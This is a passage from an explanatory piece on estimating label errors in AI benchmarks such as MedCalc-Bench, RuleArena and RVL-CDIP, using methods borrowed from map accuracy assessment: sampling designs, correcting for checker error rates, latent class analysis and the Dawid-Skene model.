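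The same problem can arise when people check a model's answers, if the model makes mistakes that people also make. Suppose the checkers accept 95% of right answers and, in general, 10% of wrong ones, but they accept 40% of this model's wrong answers because its mistakes are plausible. If the model's true accuracy is 80%, they will accept 84% of its answers, and correcting for the general rates will raise that estimate to 87%, further from the true figure.

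Small mistakes in the experts' estimated error rates matter most when an audit looks for rare label errors. Suppose experts accept 95% of a benchmark's labels, and the auditor knows that they accept 20% of wrong labels. If they accept 98% of right labels, the corrected share of wrong labels is 3.8%. At 97% it is 2.6%, at 96% it is 1.3%, and at 95% it is zero. To measure the share of right labels that experts accept to within one percentage point, the auditor would need their verdicts on about 1,100 labels known to be right.

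Checking more of the model's answers doesn't reduce this uncertainty. In the example with 78% accepted answers, suppose the checkers' rates come from a trial with 200 right answers and 50 wrong ones. Choi and colleagues' formula then gives an uncertainty of about 3.5 percentage points either way in the corrected accuracy, even with an unlimited number of checked answers.

The uncertainty also grows as the gap between the two rates shrinks, because the formula divides by that gap. This makes many language models poor checkers despite high accuracy. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, 84% of its verdicts were right. But GPT-5.5 answers 80.5% of the questions correctly, so accepting every answer would have been right nearly as often. Choi and colleagues calculate that measuring this judge's error rates would take four times as many human labels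 as checking a sample of GPT-5.5's answers by hand. Of the 56 pairs of model and judge they tried on this test, only 6 would have saved any human labels.

Error rates from one set of items can also be wrong for another. Guo used two language models as judges and counted a label as wrong when both rejected it. On 323 images from a deliberately difficult test, they rejected about 17% of the labels, while the true error rate by ReImageNet was 32.4%. The corrected figure depended on where the judges' error rates came from:

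| Images used to measure the judges | Right labels they rejected | Wrong labels they rejected | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ImageNet images | about 3% | 47% | 32.4% |
| Images that eight models all got wrong | about 14% | 66% | 5.8% |
| Images chosen by a rule like the difficult test's own | about 8% | 72% | 14.1% |

The last two sets also contained difficult images, so an auditor might reasonably have expected them to be better guides than the random images. The random images gave the right answer partly by luck, because they included only about 32 wrong labels, too few to measure the judges precisely. On ImageNet-A, a different set of difficult images, the judges rejected only 1 of the 14 labels that a person had found to be wrong without seeing the judges' verdicts. The corrected error rate there was at most 3%, whereas the person found 10%.

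All of these corrections need some items with known right answers, which the auditor lacked in the first place. A small set may be feasible even if a full reference is not, but it must resemble the items under audit. Choi and colleagues note that if nobody knows the checker's error rates, a single verdict per item cannot determine the true accuracy without further assumptions. The auditor then needs repeated labels, a panel to settle disagreements, or a statistical method such as latent class analysis, which estimates error rates from the pattern of agreement among several imperfect sources.

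## Finding or building a reference for a benchmark

The fourth premise is that someone can obtain a reference, as Haklay could for England's roads. Few benchmarks have an official list of answers to compare with their labels. Some have an official rule that determines the answers, such as a tax form, an airline's baggage policy or the formula for a medical score. An auditor must then apply the rule to each item, and can make the same mistakes as the benchmark's builders.

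### Medical scores with published formulas

MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can compute a medical score from a description of a patient. One such score is the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates how conscious the patient is. The 1,047 test items cover 55 calculations. The formulas are public, but the builders relied on language models to apply them. GPT-3.5 matched patients with questions, GPT-4 picked the relevant values out of the notes, and a script for each score did the arithmetic.

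In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) first had Gemini 2.5 Pro review each label, along with a record of how the builders had derived it. They ran the review five times per item and flagged 279 labels (26.6%) as likely errors because at least four runs rejected them. In one case, GPT-4 had apparently mistaken a haemoglobin value for albumin. In another, the script for the Glasgow Coma Scale had counted one component twice. In a third, the question asked for a correction that applies to patients with high blood sugar, although this patient's was low.

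The same model then recalculated every score without access to the stored label. The five runs agreed closely enough to produce a new label for 887 items. The new label differed from the stored one by more than 5% on 220 of these items and was "unknown" on another 66, because the notes did not allow a calculation. Together these 286 items make up 27.3% of the whole test.

Three physicians then worked through 50 of the items on which the two labels differed most, with one physician per item. They agreed with the new label on 37 items (74%) and with the original on 10 (20%).

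Ye and colleagues conclude that at least 27% of the labels are probably wrong or impossible to compute, but the physicians' verdicts do not establish that minimum. The physicians rejected 80% of the original labels on the 50 items. If that rate held for all 286 items, about 229 labels would be wrong, or 22% of the test. The rejection rate across all 286 could be lower, because the 50 items had the largest discrepancies. The close match between 26.6% and 27.3% adds little support, since both figures come from Gemini 2.5 Pro and any rule it consistently gets wrong would raise both.

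The other 761 items, which no physician examined, may also contain errors. The old and new labels agree to within 5% on 601 of them, but the five runs did not converge on an answer for the remaining 160. Ye and colleagues nevertheless treat the labels as agreeing on all 761 when they estimate the average size of the errors across the whole test. An earlier clinician review of the same benchmark had recommended removing 10.3% of the items, so the two audits gave very different figures.

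Four leading models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original labels on the 887 items, and Ye and colleagues report that these labels understate the models' accuracy by 16 to 23 percentage points. Part of that difference could come from mistakes that the models share with Gemini. The physicians' labels allow a more independent comparison. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, and scored both against the physicians' labels. In the last phase of training, the copy trained on the original labels averaged 38.4%, and the copy trained on recomputed labels averaged 51.9%. The gap would be smaller on typical items, because the physicians labeled items where the original and recomputed labels disagreed.

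### Tax forms and other written rules

Some benchmarks include the official source in the question. The model receives a policy and a case and has to apply the policy to the case, so an auditor can check the stored answer against that policy. Xiao and Cai (2026) examined nine such benchmarks in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*.

One of them, RuleArena Tax, consists of questions about how much tax a person owes or how large a refund they are due. On the tax form, line 22 is line 18 minus line 21, or zero if the result is negative. The program that produced the stored answers did not replace negative results with zero. The table shows the effect in one case, in dollars.

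| Step | Stored calculation | With the instruction applied |
|---|---|---|
| Line 18 minus line 21 (7,102 − 8,192) | −1,090 | −1,090 |
| Amount entered on line 22 | −1,090 | 0 |
| Other taxes minus payments | 703 | 703 |
| Final amount | −387 (refund) | 703 (tax owed) |

A model that followed the form would answer $703 and be marked wrong. Restoring the instruction changed 27 of the 300 stored answers. When Xiao and Cai then rescored three models' existing answers, the number accepted rose from 209 to 224 for Haiku 5.5, from 241 to 261 for GPT6 Luna and from 195 to 220 for Gemma 4 31B. Haiku's lead over Gemma fell from 14 answers to 4, but the order of the models stayed the same.

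Rerunning the program that generated a benchmark's labels does not test whether they are correct. OpenExempt is a benchmark on how much of a debtor's property the law protects from creditors. In one Arizona case, a married couple owns a car worth $48,900, and the law lets each spouse protect $15,000 of a vehicle's value. The benchmark's notes record a combined allowance of $30,000, but the program applied the allowance only once, so the stored maximum is $15,000, and rerunning the program gives the same figure.

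A correct label doesn't guarantee a correct program either. In a tax case from DeonticBench, Alice supports her father Bob and can claim a $2,000 exemption for each of them. The reference program counts Bob twice and leaves Alice out, so it still gets the correct total of $4,000. The label is fine for scoring models on this case, but using the program to label new cases would produce errors.

Some failures that look like label errors come from the scoring software. LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, includes 96 tax questions with numerical answers. Its scorer deleted decimal points, which turned $259,487.13 into 25,948,713. It also rejected every answer when the right amount was zero. Fixing both faults, without changing any labels, raised the number of accepted answers from 8 or 9 to between 87 and 91 for each of the three models tested.

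These findings don't give an error rate for any of the nine benchmarks. Xiao and Cai checked some properties of every record, such as whether identical inputs had the same label, but read only selected cases closely. They used language models to help with the reading and had no legal or tax experts. They warn that records they did not flag may still be wrong.

### Outdated and ambiguous sources

An official rule can change after someone has written the label. One MedCalc-Bench question involves converting a dose of the opioid methadone to its morphine equivalent. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used to recommend multiplying methadone doses above 60 mg a day by 12. It now recommends multiplying by 4.7 and cautions that the conversion becomes unreliable at higher doses. A daily dose of 70 mg equals 840 mg of morphine under the old rule and 329 mg under the new one. Ye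 and colleagues note that some US states still appear to follow the old schedule. An auditor who compared a label based on the old rule with the current guideline would record a large error, although the label may have been right when it was written and may still be right in some states.

Maps have the same problem when a new road appears in one source before the other. The comparison around Heidelberg avoided it by using two datasets from the same spring. A benchmark auditor can similarly record which edition of a rule each label follows. But if the question doesn't name the edition, a model can't determine which answer will be marked correct.

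Patients' notes can lack other necessary details. Many notes in MedCalc-Bench describe several weeks of treatment, but the question does not specify whether to calculate the score on admission, when the patient was sickest or at discharge. The physicians' comments suggest that such gaps caused a substantial share of the disagreements.

Other rules are ambiguous even when they are current. In RuleArena Airline, models must calculate the total cost of a trip, including baggage fees. The supplied policy allows free bags but does not specify which of a passenger's bags are free. In one case, the total is $1,019 if the second and third items are free and $949 if the second and fifth are. The stored answer is $949 because the benchmark's program applies the free allowances where they save the most. Telling models to find the lowest cost would remove the ambiguity, but it would also change the question,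 so researchers would have to collect new answers from every model.

The source may also justify a label that can't be worked out from the question alone. In one LegalBench item, the full tax law justifies the stored answer, but the extract shown to the model omits the tax rates. Comparing the label with the law would find no error, even though a model restricted to the extract can't work out the answer. Similarly, PolicyGuardBench tests whether a model can tell from a summary of some actions if they break a policy, but its stricter test set contains 60 groups of identical inputs with opposite labels. A model that answers identical inputs identically will contradict at least 61 of the 11,545 labels. The summaries may have dropped the details that distinguished the cases. If so, the policy alone isn't enough to determine which labels to change.

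Correcting a benchmark also creates more than one version of it, and readers can't tell whether two published scores are comparable unless they know which version each used. Two revised versions of MedCalc-Bench came out in November 2025, and work on another began in December. The scores Anthropic published in January 2026 were much closer to those Ye and colleagues obtained with the original version than to those they obtained with a revised one.

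### Image sets labelled from maps

Some test sets get their labels directly from a map. *Data-Centric Benchmark for Label Noise Estimation and Ranking in Remote Sensing* (Nogueira, Diaconu and colleagues, 2026) notes that many large datasets of satellite and aerial images take their labels from existing maps, automatic procedures or crowds, because outlining every object by hand is slow. It cites estimates that 8.0% to 38.5% of labels in real-world datasets of all kinds are wrong.

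If a benchmark's image labels come from a map, features missing from the map will also be missing from the labels, and a model that recognises them will lose points. If someone had labelled images of the Heidelberg region from OSM in 2014, more than half of the farmland would have had no farmland label. Labels from CORINE would omit any lake smaller than 25 hectares, even if it was clearly visible in the image.

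An official map could serve as the reference if it is independent of the map that supplied the labels, more accurate than that map, and from the same date as the images. If it were newer than the images, a field that had since become a housing estate would count as a label error, even if the label was correct when the image was taken.

Nogueira and colleagues needed no outside reference because they started with good labels and damaged them. They took hand-drawn building outlines from SpaceNet8, a set of satellite images of Louisiana and Germany, and cut the images into small tiles. A program then introduced one of seven kinds of error into each of 5,000 training tiles. These included deleting 30% to 60% of the buildings, inserting up to five from other images, and shifting every outline by up to 20 pixels in each direction (6 to 16 metres on the ground, depending on the image). Because the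 original outlines are kept, researchers know how bad each damaged label is and can test whether a method ranks the tiles correctly. Another 1,298 tiles keep their original labels for validation and testing.

Real map errors are less random than artificial ones, since volunteers may leave out whole districts, as they did in OSM's early coverage of England. A method that finds scattered, artificial errors might not detect that every building in a village is missing.

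### Definitions for 400,000 scanned pages

When no outside source exists, someone has to build a reference by relabelling the items. ReImageNet did this, but its annotators had class names with established meanings, such as animal species. RVL-CDIP, a set of scanned pages, lacked such names. Its pages come from about seven million documents that US tobacco companies had to release in lawsuits, and its labels come from the archive's index. Library staff probably assigned the labels, though nobody documented this. The benchmark's builders chose 16 categories, partly because each had at least 25,000 documents in the archive, and published no definitions.

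Larson and Leach therefore had to write the definitions themselves before they could count any errors. They read 1,000 training pages from each category and described what they found. Where two categories overlapped, they often followed the existing labels and put a type of document in the category where it was more common. For example, bank cheques made up 8.8% of the "budget" pages they read and 3.8% of the "invoice" pages, so they assigned cheques to "budget".

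This makes the reference depend partly on the labels it is meant to check. Each category has about 25,000 pages, so if those shares hold throughout, about 950 cheques labelled "invoice" count as errors under this rule. Under the opposite rule, about 2,200 cheques labelled "budget" would count as errors instead. Both rules are defensible, and neither is official.

Seven undergraduate volunteers then reviewed all 400,000 pages over about two years, an average of about 57,000 each. They worked in batches of 1,000 pages from a single category and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether each page met the definition. The project lead checked every "no" and "unsure", but only a sample of the "yes" answers. Undetected mistakes are therefore more likely to be wrong labels that the volunteers accepted than correct labels that they rejected.

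The reviewers also knew the stored category, since they were judging whether the page fitted it. Checking one category is faster than choosing among 16, but it may make people more willing to accept a doubtful label. On a trial sample of 1,500 pages from five categories, agreement between reviewers had a kappa of 0.74.

Error rates vary widely between categories. The table shows some of these rates, with separate figures for pages that fit no category, pages that belong in a different one, and pages that fit several.

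| Stored category | Fits no category | Belongs elsewhere | Fits several | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resume | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Specification | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 3.4% |
| Email | 8.1% | 1.3% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| Form | 4.5% | 3.6% | 6.1% | 14.3% |
| Budget | 4.9% | 8.5% | 3.9% | 17.4% |
| Letter | 15.3% | 15.5% | 0.4% | 31.3% |
| All 16 categories | 5.2% | 3.8% | 1.5% | 10.5% |

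Resumes are easy to recognise, but the difference between a letter and a memo is often unclear. Larson and Leach acknowledge that another team would draw some boundaries elsewhere, so their 10.5% error rate depends on their own definitions. Some errors don't depend on fine distinctions, however. The benchmark contains nearly 500 copies of a notice that the image is not available online, and 375 of them are labelled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels classified all 54 copies in the test set as advertisements.

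### Model accuracy after the repair

Larson and Leach repaired the labels and tested several models again. The table shows the results for LayoutLMv3, the most accurate model they retrained. The last row also corrects two other defects. About 35% of the test pages have a near-copy in the training set, and 92% of all pages carry an identification code from the lawsuits, which a model can use to guess the category without processing the rest of the page.

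| Test set | Training labels | Test pages | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | Original | 40,000 | 94.8% |
| Pages with wrong or unsure labels removed | Original | 35,280 | 97.2% |
| Labels corrected where possible, other faulty pages removed | Original | 36,446 | 94.6% |
| Labels corrected where possible, other faulty pages removed | Corrected | 36,446 | 97.5% |
| The same, without near-copies or identification codes | Corrected | 23,132 | 96.5% |

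Removing the faulty pages raises accuracy by 2.4 points without any change to the model, partly because these pages include the most confusing ones. Putting 1,166 of them back with corrected labels erases the gain, because the model still gives most of them their old labels. Only a model retrained on corrected labels does well on the corrected test.

The repair also reversed the ranking of two models. On the original test, LayoutLM, an older document model, scored 93.4% and a simple linear classifier scored 93.1%. With all the defects removed, the linear classifier scored 96.0% and LayoutLM 95.2%.

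A model trained and tested under one set of definitions will do well under them, so documents from outside the archive give better evidence for the corrected labels. On 1,002 such pages, LayoutLMv3 scored 83.7% when trained on the original labels and 97.2% when trained on the corrected ones. Almost all of the gain came from 176 handwritten pages, of which models trained on the original labels recognised between 16% and 31% and models trained on the corrected labels recognised 93%. Larson and Leach chose and labelled the outside pages by their own definitions too, but whether a page is handwritten is less open to dispute than whether it is a letter or a memo.

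### Sampling rules from map assessment

Few teams can spend two years on a review, but an auditor who only wants to know the error rate can check a sample of the labels. Map-makers can't visit every field either, so they have developed rules for choosing which places to check. Stehman and Foody, in *Key Issues in Rigorous Accuracy Assessment of Land Cover Products*, treat probability sampling as the most important rule. Every place on the map must have some chance of selection, and the analyst must know that chance for each place in the sample.

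Neither of the audits based on official rules meets this condition for a whole benchmark. The physicians' 50 items came from those on which the labels disagreed, so the rest of MedCalc-Bench had no chance of selection. Xiao and Cai picked many of their cases because they looked suspicious. Both methods are good at finding errors but can't show how common errors are.

The chances of selection can be unequal. Map-makers often divide the map into groups, called strata, and sample some more heavily, for example to get enough places from a rare class. They then weight each result by the number of places it represents. A benchmark auditor can form strata from anything known about every item, such as its stored label or whether an automatic check flagged it. The auditor can't use the true label, because only the reviewed items have one. To find harmful comments that a moderation test has mislabelled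 as "harmless", the auditor therefore has to sample from the many comments with that label.

The reference must be more accurate than the map, close to it in date, and based on the same class definitions. It may use the same images as the map if people examine them more carefully, although the two may then share mistakes. Stehman and Foody also recommend having two or more people label a random subset independently, without seeing the map's labels, to measure how consistent they are.

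If reviewers can't decide on some items, the auditor should report how many and not quietly replace them with easier ones. In RVL-CDIP, counting the pages reviewers were unsure about as errors would raise the error rate from 10.5% to 11.5%.

### Errors among the items that nobody flagged

Suppose an automatic check flags 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 items. Experts review all 100 and a random 90 of the other 900.

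| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items in the benchmark | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Items reviewed | 100 | 90 | 190 |
| Wrong labels found | 60 | 3 | 63 |
| Benchmark items that each reviewed item represents | 1 | 10 | |
| Estimated wrong labels | 60 | 30 | 90 |

The estimated error rate is 90/1,000, or 9%. Counting only the errors among the flagged items would give 6%, which is too low because it leaves out any errors among the unflagged ones. Dividing the 63 errors by the 190 reviewed items would give 33%, which is too high because flagged items make up more than half of the sample but only a tenth of the benchmark.

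The 9% is uncertain because it depends on just three errors, each standing for ten items. An exact binomial calculation gives a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 9.4% for the error rate among unflagged items. That means between 6 and 85 wrong labels in the 900, so the rate for the whole benchmark could be from about 6.6% to 14.5%. The common shortcut of adding and subtracting two standard errors isn't suitable for so few errors, and here it gives a lower limit below zero.

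Reviewers' mistakes carry the same weight. If reviewers wrongly reject 2% of correct labels, they will report one or two false errors among the 90 on average, raising the benchmark's estimated error rate by about 1.7 percentage points. The rule that the reference must be better than the map therefore matters most for the unflagged items.

This design could have given MedCalc-Bench a defensible error rate. The recomputed labels disagree with the originals on 286 test items, give no settled answer on 160 and agree on 601. If physicians reviewed a random 50 items from each group and rejected 30, 20 and 2 of the original labels, respectively, the estimate would be 286 × 0.6 + 160 × 0.4 + 601 × 0.04, or about 260 wrong labels, which is 25% of the test. Only about 24 of those would come from the largest group, but nobody would know that without sampling it.

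### How many items to review

For planning, Stehman and Foody give a standard formula for the number of items to sample at random from a group:

n = z² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected share of correct labels (or of wrong ones, which gives the same result), d is the acceptable margin of error, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. In the example above, p is 1/30 for the unflagged items. Estimating their error rate to within 2 percentage points would take about 310 items, or about 230 after correcting for the group's small size of 900. A margin of 1 point would take about 520 after the same correction.

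For large groups, precision depends on the number of items reviewed and hardly at all on the share of the group reviewed, so a benchmark as big as RVL-CDIP can be checked with a relatively small sample. With d set at 5 points, the formula gives its largest result, 384 items, when p is 0.5. Reviewing 384 pages from each of the 16 categories, or 6,144 in all, would therefore be enough to estimate every category's error rate to within about 5 points.

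The calculation assumes that the items are independent. Neighbouring map pixels tend to share errors, so a cluster of them may provide only as much evidence as a few independent points. An auditor should likewise sample distinct questions rather than several variants of one.

An estimated error rate depends on how pages are reviewed as well as on how many are sampled. In an earlier study, Larson and colleagues reviewed 16,000 of RVL-CDIP's training pages and estimated an error rate of 8.1%, plus or minus 0.4 points. The full review found 9.0% on the same part of the data. Both figures exclude pages that fit several categories. Larson and Leach suggest that people who read a whole category notice more borderline pages, and that some patterns only become visible across thousands of documents. The team had also become more familiar with the material. Reviewing a larger sample in the same way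 as the first would not have closed this gap.

Even a modest sample may be hard to get if the reviewers have to be physicians or lawyers. Foody (2015), in *An assessment of citizen contributed ground reference data*, observes that map-makers often find the official guidelines impractical for this reason, and that volunteers could supply more reference data if the data were good enough. Volunteers are a doubtful reference for labels that crowd workers produced, unless the volunteers have better training, clearer definitions or more time. RVL-CDIP's undergraduates had definitions and a lead who checked their rejections. At their average pace, they would have needed less than two weeks for the 6,144 pages, but the other 393,856 labels would have stayed unchanged.

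## Estimating label quality without a reference

Premise 4 fails for some benchmarks because they have no official answers, no written rule that determines them, and no experts with time to check even a few hundred items. The auditor still has the labels, perhaps a log of how annotators produced them, and further opinions on the same items from other people or from models. Geographers often have just as little to work with, because most countries have no free official land-use map, so they have tried to judge OpenStreetMap with intrinsic checks, which use only the data and its history.

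### Clues in OpenStreetMap's edit history

OSM keeps almost every past version of its data. Barron, Neis and Zipf (2014), in *A Comprehensive Framework for Intrinsic OpenStreetMap Quality Analysis*, present a program that calculates more than 25 indicators from this history. They tried it on San Francisco, Madrid and Yaoundé.

One indicator is how fast the map grows. Volunteers usually map motorways first, then main roads and residential streets, and finally tracks and paths. If the total length of motorways has stopped growing while volunteers keep adding smaller roads, the motorways are probably almost complete. In San Francisco, the total length of motorways had stayed at 491 km since May 2011 and that of residential streets at about 1,790 km since April 2012, so only the minor roads still looked unfinished.

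Growth can also stop because nobody is mapping. Yaoundé averaged 1.2 active contributors a month, and its road network grew in occasional jumps that were probably bulk imports. Barron and colleagues concluded that nobody could judge the completeness of its roads without a reference.

Missing attributes are easier to interpret. Most buildings of any size should have a house number or name, so the program counts those without one. Only 10.2% of San Francisco's buildings had one in OSM, and 4.0% of Madrid's. In Yaoundé, someone had imported 123,204 buildings in a single month, and only four buildings in the city had a number or name. Counting them reveals gaps without an official map, but it doesn't show whether the recorded numbers are right. It would also overstate the gap in a city where many buildings have no official number.

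The program also compares the current position of each road junction with its previous one. In Madrid, many junctions had moved by up to 15 metres in roughly the same direction. A volunteer may have realigned the roads to match a better aerial photograph or a worse one, and the history alone doesn't show which.

Barron and colleagues accept that absolute statements about quality are possible only with a good reference dataset. They suggest testing the indicators against a reference where one exists, to find out which can be trusted elsewhere. Their work later helped motivate ohsome, a platform from the Heidelberg institute HeiGIT that analyses OSM's history worldwide.

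In *Understanding Completeness and Diversity Patterns of OSM-Based Land-Use and Land-Cover Dataset*, Wang, Zhou and Tian (2020) measured completeness in China as the share of each district's land to which OSM gave any class. This requires only the district's total area. They also calculated a diversity index, which is zero if one class covers all the mapped land and highest if all 12 classes cover equal shares. A district mapped entirely as forest would therefore have a completeness of 100% and a diversity of zero. Many of the most complete regions had low diversity.

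Neither measure shows whether a mapped forest is really a forest. Wang and colleagues had no official map of China to check this against, so they made a small reference of their own. Two people labeled 3,464 points by hand from Google Earth images, and a third joined in when they disagreed. OSM's class matched the hand label at 82.2% of the points.

### Linus' law

Linus' law is a saying among software developers, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." If it also holds for maps, the number of people who have worked on an area indicates how good its data are. Haklay, Basiouka and colleagues (2010) tested this on OSM in three studies and found that it holds for positional accuracy, which improved as the number of contributors per square kilometre rose, with little further improvement beyond about 15 contributors.

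The test required a reference, because the researchers measured how far OSM's roads in England lay from those in official data. Anyone who uses the number of contributors to judge quality in Cameroon is assuming that the relationship found in England holds there too. The result also concerns position, while most benchmark labels are categories. Barron and colleagues cite work on OSM's tags which found that features with more contributors do not necessarily have more tags.

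Mistakes in software can also be easier to notice than mistakes in maps. A bug can make a program crash, whereas a footpath tagged as a cycle track may bother nobody for years. Wrong benchmark labels are more like the mistagged footpath, because a model loses a point and the result looks like an ordinary model error unless someone reads the item.

### Counterparts in annotation logs

Some of OSM's indicators have a counterpart in the records that annotation teams keep.

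| Indicator in OSM | Counterpart in an annotation log | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Edit history | Changes to a label, with dates and reasons | Well, if people revise the labels. A label that someone wrote once has no history |
| Contribution growth | None for the items, since a test set has a fixed size | Poorly. The nearest equivalent is how many new errors each round of review finds |
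| Missing attributes | Blank fields, or no record of who chose a label and from what source | Well for gaps, but it gives no evidence about the labels that are present |
| Number of contributors | Number of people who labelled each item | Partly, because annotators seldom see and correct each other's work |
| Spacing of points on an outline | Spacing of points on the outline of an object in a picture | Well, but only for tests with outlines |

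OSM contributors edit a shared map, so later volunteers can correct earlier mistakes. Benchmark annotators usually answer separately, and a program combines their answers. An auditor can therefore learn more about label quality by comparing the individual answers than by counting the annotators, but only if the benchmark publishes those answers along with the final labels.

Maps often lack records of their sources too. Mooney and colleagues counted how many of OSM's tagged lines and outlines also had a tag for the data's source or description. In Austria 49.2% did, but in each of the other eleven countries and regions the share was below 5%. In Brittany it was 0.1%, although much of the data there came from bulk imports.

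An annotation log can also hold evidence that OSM lacks, such as how long a person spent on each item, how often they answered "unsure", and whether they gave the same answer when they saw an item twice. Fast or inconsistent answers justify a closer look. But these measures can miss systematic errors, because an annotator who believes that every striped cat is a tiger can be both quick and consistent.

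Checks for contradictions need no log. For example, RVL-CDIP's test set contains 54 copies of the "image not available" notice that Larson and Leach found. Forty-three are labeled "advertisement" and 11 have some other label. If identical pages deserve identical labels, at least 11 of the 54 labels must be wrong, whatever the right label is. The human reviewers rejected all 54 because the notice fits none of the 16 categories, so the contradiction revealed about a fifth of the errors.

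### Accuracy from the agreement of three sources

Agreement between two sources doesn't show which is more accurate, but comparing three can. Latent class analysis treats the right answers as unknown and finds the error rates that best explain the sources' answers. *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* recommends it to map-makers who lack a good reference, since they can easily run several classification methods on the same images. Foody has applied it to such classifications and, with colleagues in 2015, to labels from volunteers, which can then serve as reference data with a known error rate.

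Suppose, for example, that three sources each label a large set of items "yes" or "no", that each source is equally accurate on both labels, and that their errors are independent. With two labels, the earlier formula for how often two sources agree becomes ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), where a and b are their accuracies.

The formula becomes simpler if we replace each accuracy with a score s = 2a − 1, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect source. For any two sources:

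2 × agreement − 1 = product of their two scores

Suppose the sources agree at these rates:

| Pair | Agreement | 2 × agreement − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources 1 and 2 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Sources 1 and 3 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Sources 2 and 3 | 0.62 | 0.24 |

Multiplying the two rows that contain source 1 and dividing by the remaining row cancels the scores of sources 2 and 3, and leaves the square of source 1's score:

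0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

Source 1's score is therefore 0.8. Source 2's is 0.48/0.8 = 0.6, and source 3's is 0.32/0.8 = 0.4. Accuracy is (1 + score)/2, so the three accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, calculated without knowing any of the correct labels.

The square root could also be −0.8, which would give accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Three sources that are usually wrong in this way would agree exactly as often as three that are usually right, so the analyst has to assume the sources are better than guessing.

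The estimate is also sensitive to chance variation in small samples. With 150 items, chance can easily move an agreement figure by four percentage points. If sources 2 and 3 agreed on 58% of the items instead of 62%, source 1's estimated accuracy would be 0.99, and if they agreed on 66%, it would be 0.85.

Map researchers use the same cancellation for measurements such as wind speed, under the name triple collocation. Three datasets record the same quantity at the same places, and the analyst works with covariances, which measure how strongly two datasets vary together. If the datasets use the same scale and their errors are independent, the true variation is

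covariance of 1 and 2 × covariance of 1 and 3 / covariance of 2 and 3

and whatever variation dataset 1 shows beyond this is error. *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* cites a 2023 study that adapted the method to categories, in order to estimate the accuracy of global land-cover maps without a reference.

### When two of the sources share mistakes

Now suppose that sources 2 and 3 tend to fail on the same items. Their accuracies are still 0.8 and 0.7, but they are both wrong on 15% of the items, where independent errors would produce 6%. They now agree 80% of the time. Source 1's errors are still independent of theirs, so the other two agreement figures don't change. The same calculation gives 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.60 = 0.256 for the square of source 1's score, and these accuracies:

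| | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when sources 2 and 3 share mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Source 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Source 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

The best source, source 1, now appears to be the worst. The method counts the other two sources' shared mistakes as evidence of their accuracy, and it gives source 1 a lower estimate because source 1 doesn't share them. This error can't be detected from the calculation, because all three agreement figures are needed to calculate the three accuracies and none is left to check the result.

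A fourth source provides a check. Suppose it is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent of the other sources' errors. Sources 1, 2 and 4 then give an accuracy of 0.90 for source 1, while sources 1, 2 and 3 still give 0.75. The contradiction shows that some of the sources share mistakes, but not which ones. The six agreement figures would be the same if sources 1 and 4 shared mistakes and source 2 were right 97% of the time. If only one pair shares mistakes, a fifth independent source would identify it.

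*Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* points out that latent class models can allow for correlated errors. The analyst must then decide which sources might share errors, or have enough sources to find this out from the data. This is a serious difficulty for benchmark labels because annotators and language models often make the same mistakes. A good set of sources would include at least one that relies on different evidence from the others.

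### The Dawid-Skene model

The example with three sources assumed that each was equally accurate on both labels. Annotators are often more accurate on one than the other. For example, an annotator may miss half of the harmful comments but never label a harmless one as harmful. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a latent class model that allows for this. They designed it for medical records, in which several clinicians may record different answers about the same patient, and it has since become a standard way to combine crowd workers' answers.

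The model gives each annotator a separate confusion matrix, which contains the probability of each answer for each true label. These matrices and the true labels are both unknown, so the procedure estimates each in turn:

1. Give every item a provisional answer, such as the share of annotators who chose each label. If two of three said "harmful", the item starts as two-thirds harmful.
2. Treat the provisional answers as the truth. Calculate how often each annotator gives each answer for each true label, and how common each label is.
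3. Recalculate the probability of each label for every item. To do this, multiply how common the label is by the probability that each annotator would have given the answer they gave if that label were right. Then scale the results so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 gives more weight to better annotators. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally common, and the three sources have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and make independent errors. Source 1 answers "yes" to an item and the other two answer "no". The weight of "yes" is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054, and the weight of "no" is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056. The probability of "no" is therefore 51%. A majority vote would treat this near tie as a clear "no".

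If sources 2 and 3 share mistakes, the errors in the estimated accuracies also produce wrong labels. With estimated accuracies of 0.75, 0.97 and 0.82, the model gives "no" a 98% probability for the same item, but source 1 would be right in about two thirds of such cases. An auditor who trusted the model would replace correct labels with wrong ones and record the changes as almost certain.

The flexibility also requires more data from each annotator. On a test with four labels, each annotator's confusion matrix contains 12 error rates, and a crowd worker who labels 30 items provides little evidence for any of them. Simpler versions assume a single accuracy per person, which is easier to estimate but can't represent the annotator who misses half of the harmful comments.

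### Confident learning

Many benchmarks have only one published label per item, so there are no annotators to compare. The labels can instead be compared with a trained model's predictions. Confident learning, which Northcutt and colleagues used to estimate label errors in ten datasets, identifies items whose label has a low probability under a model.

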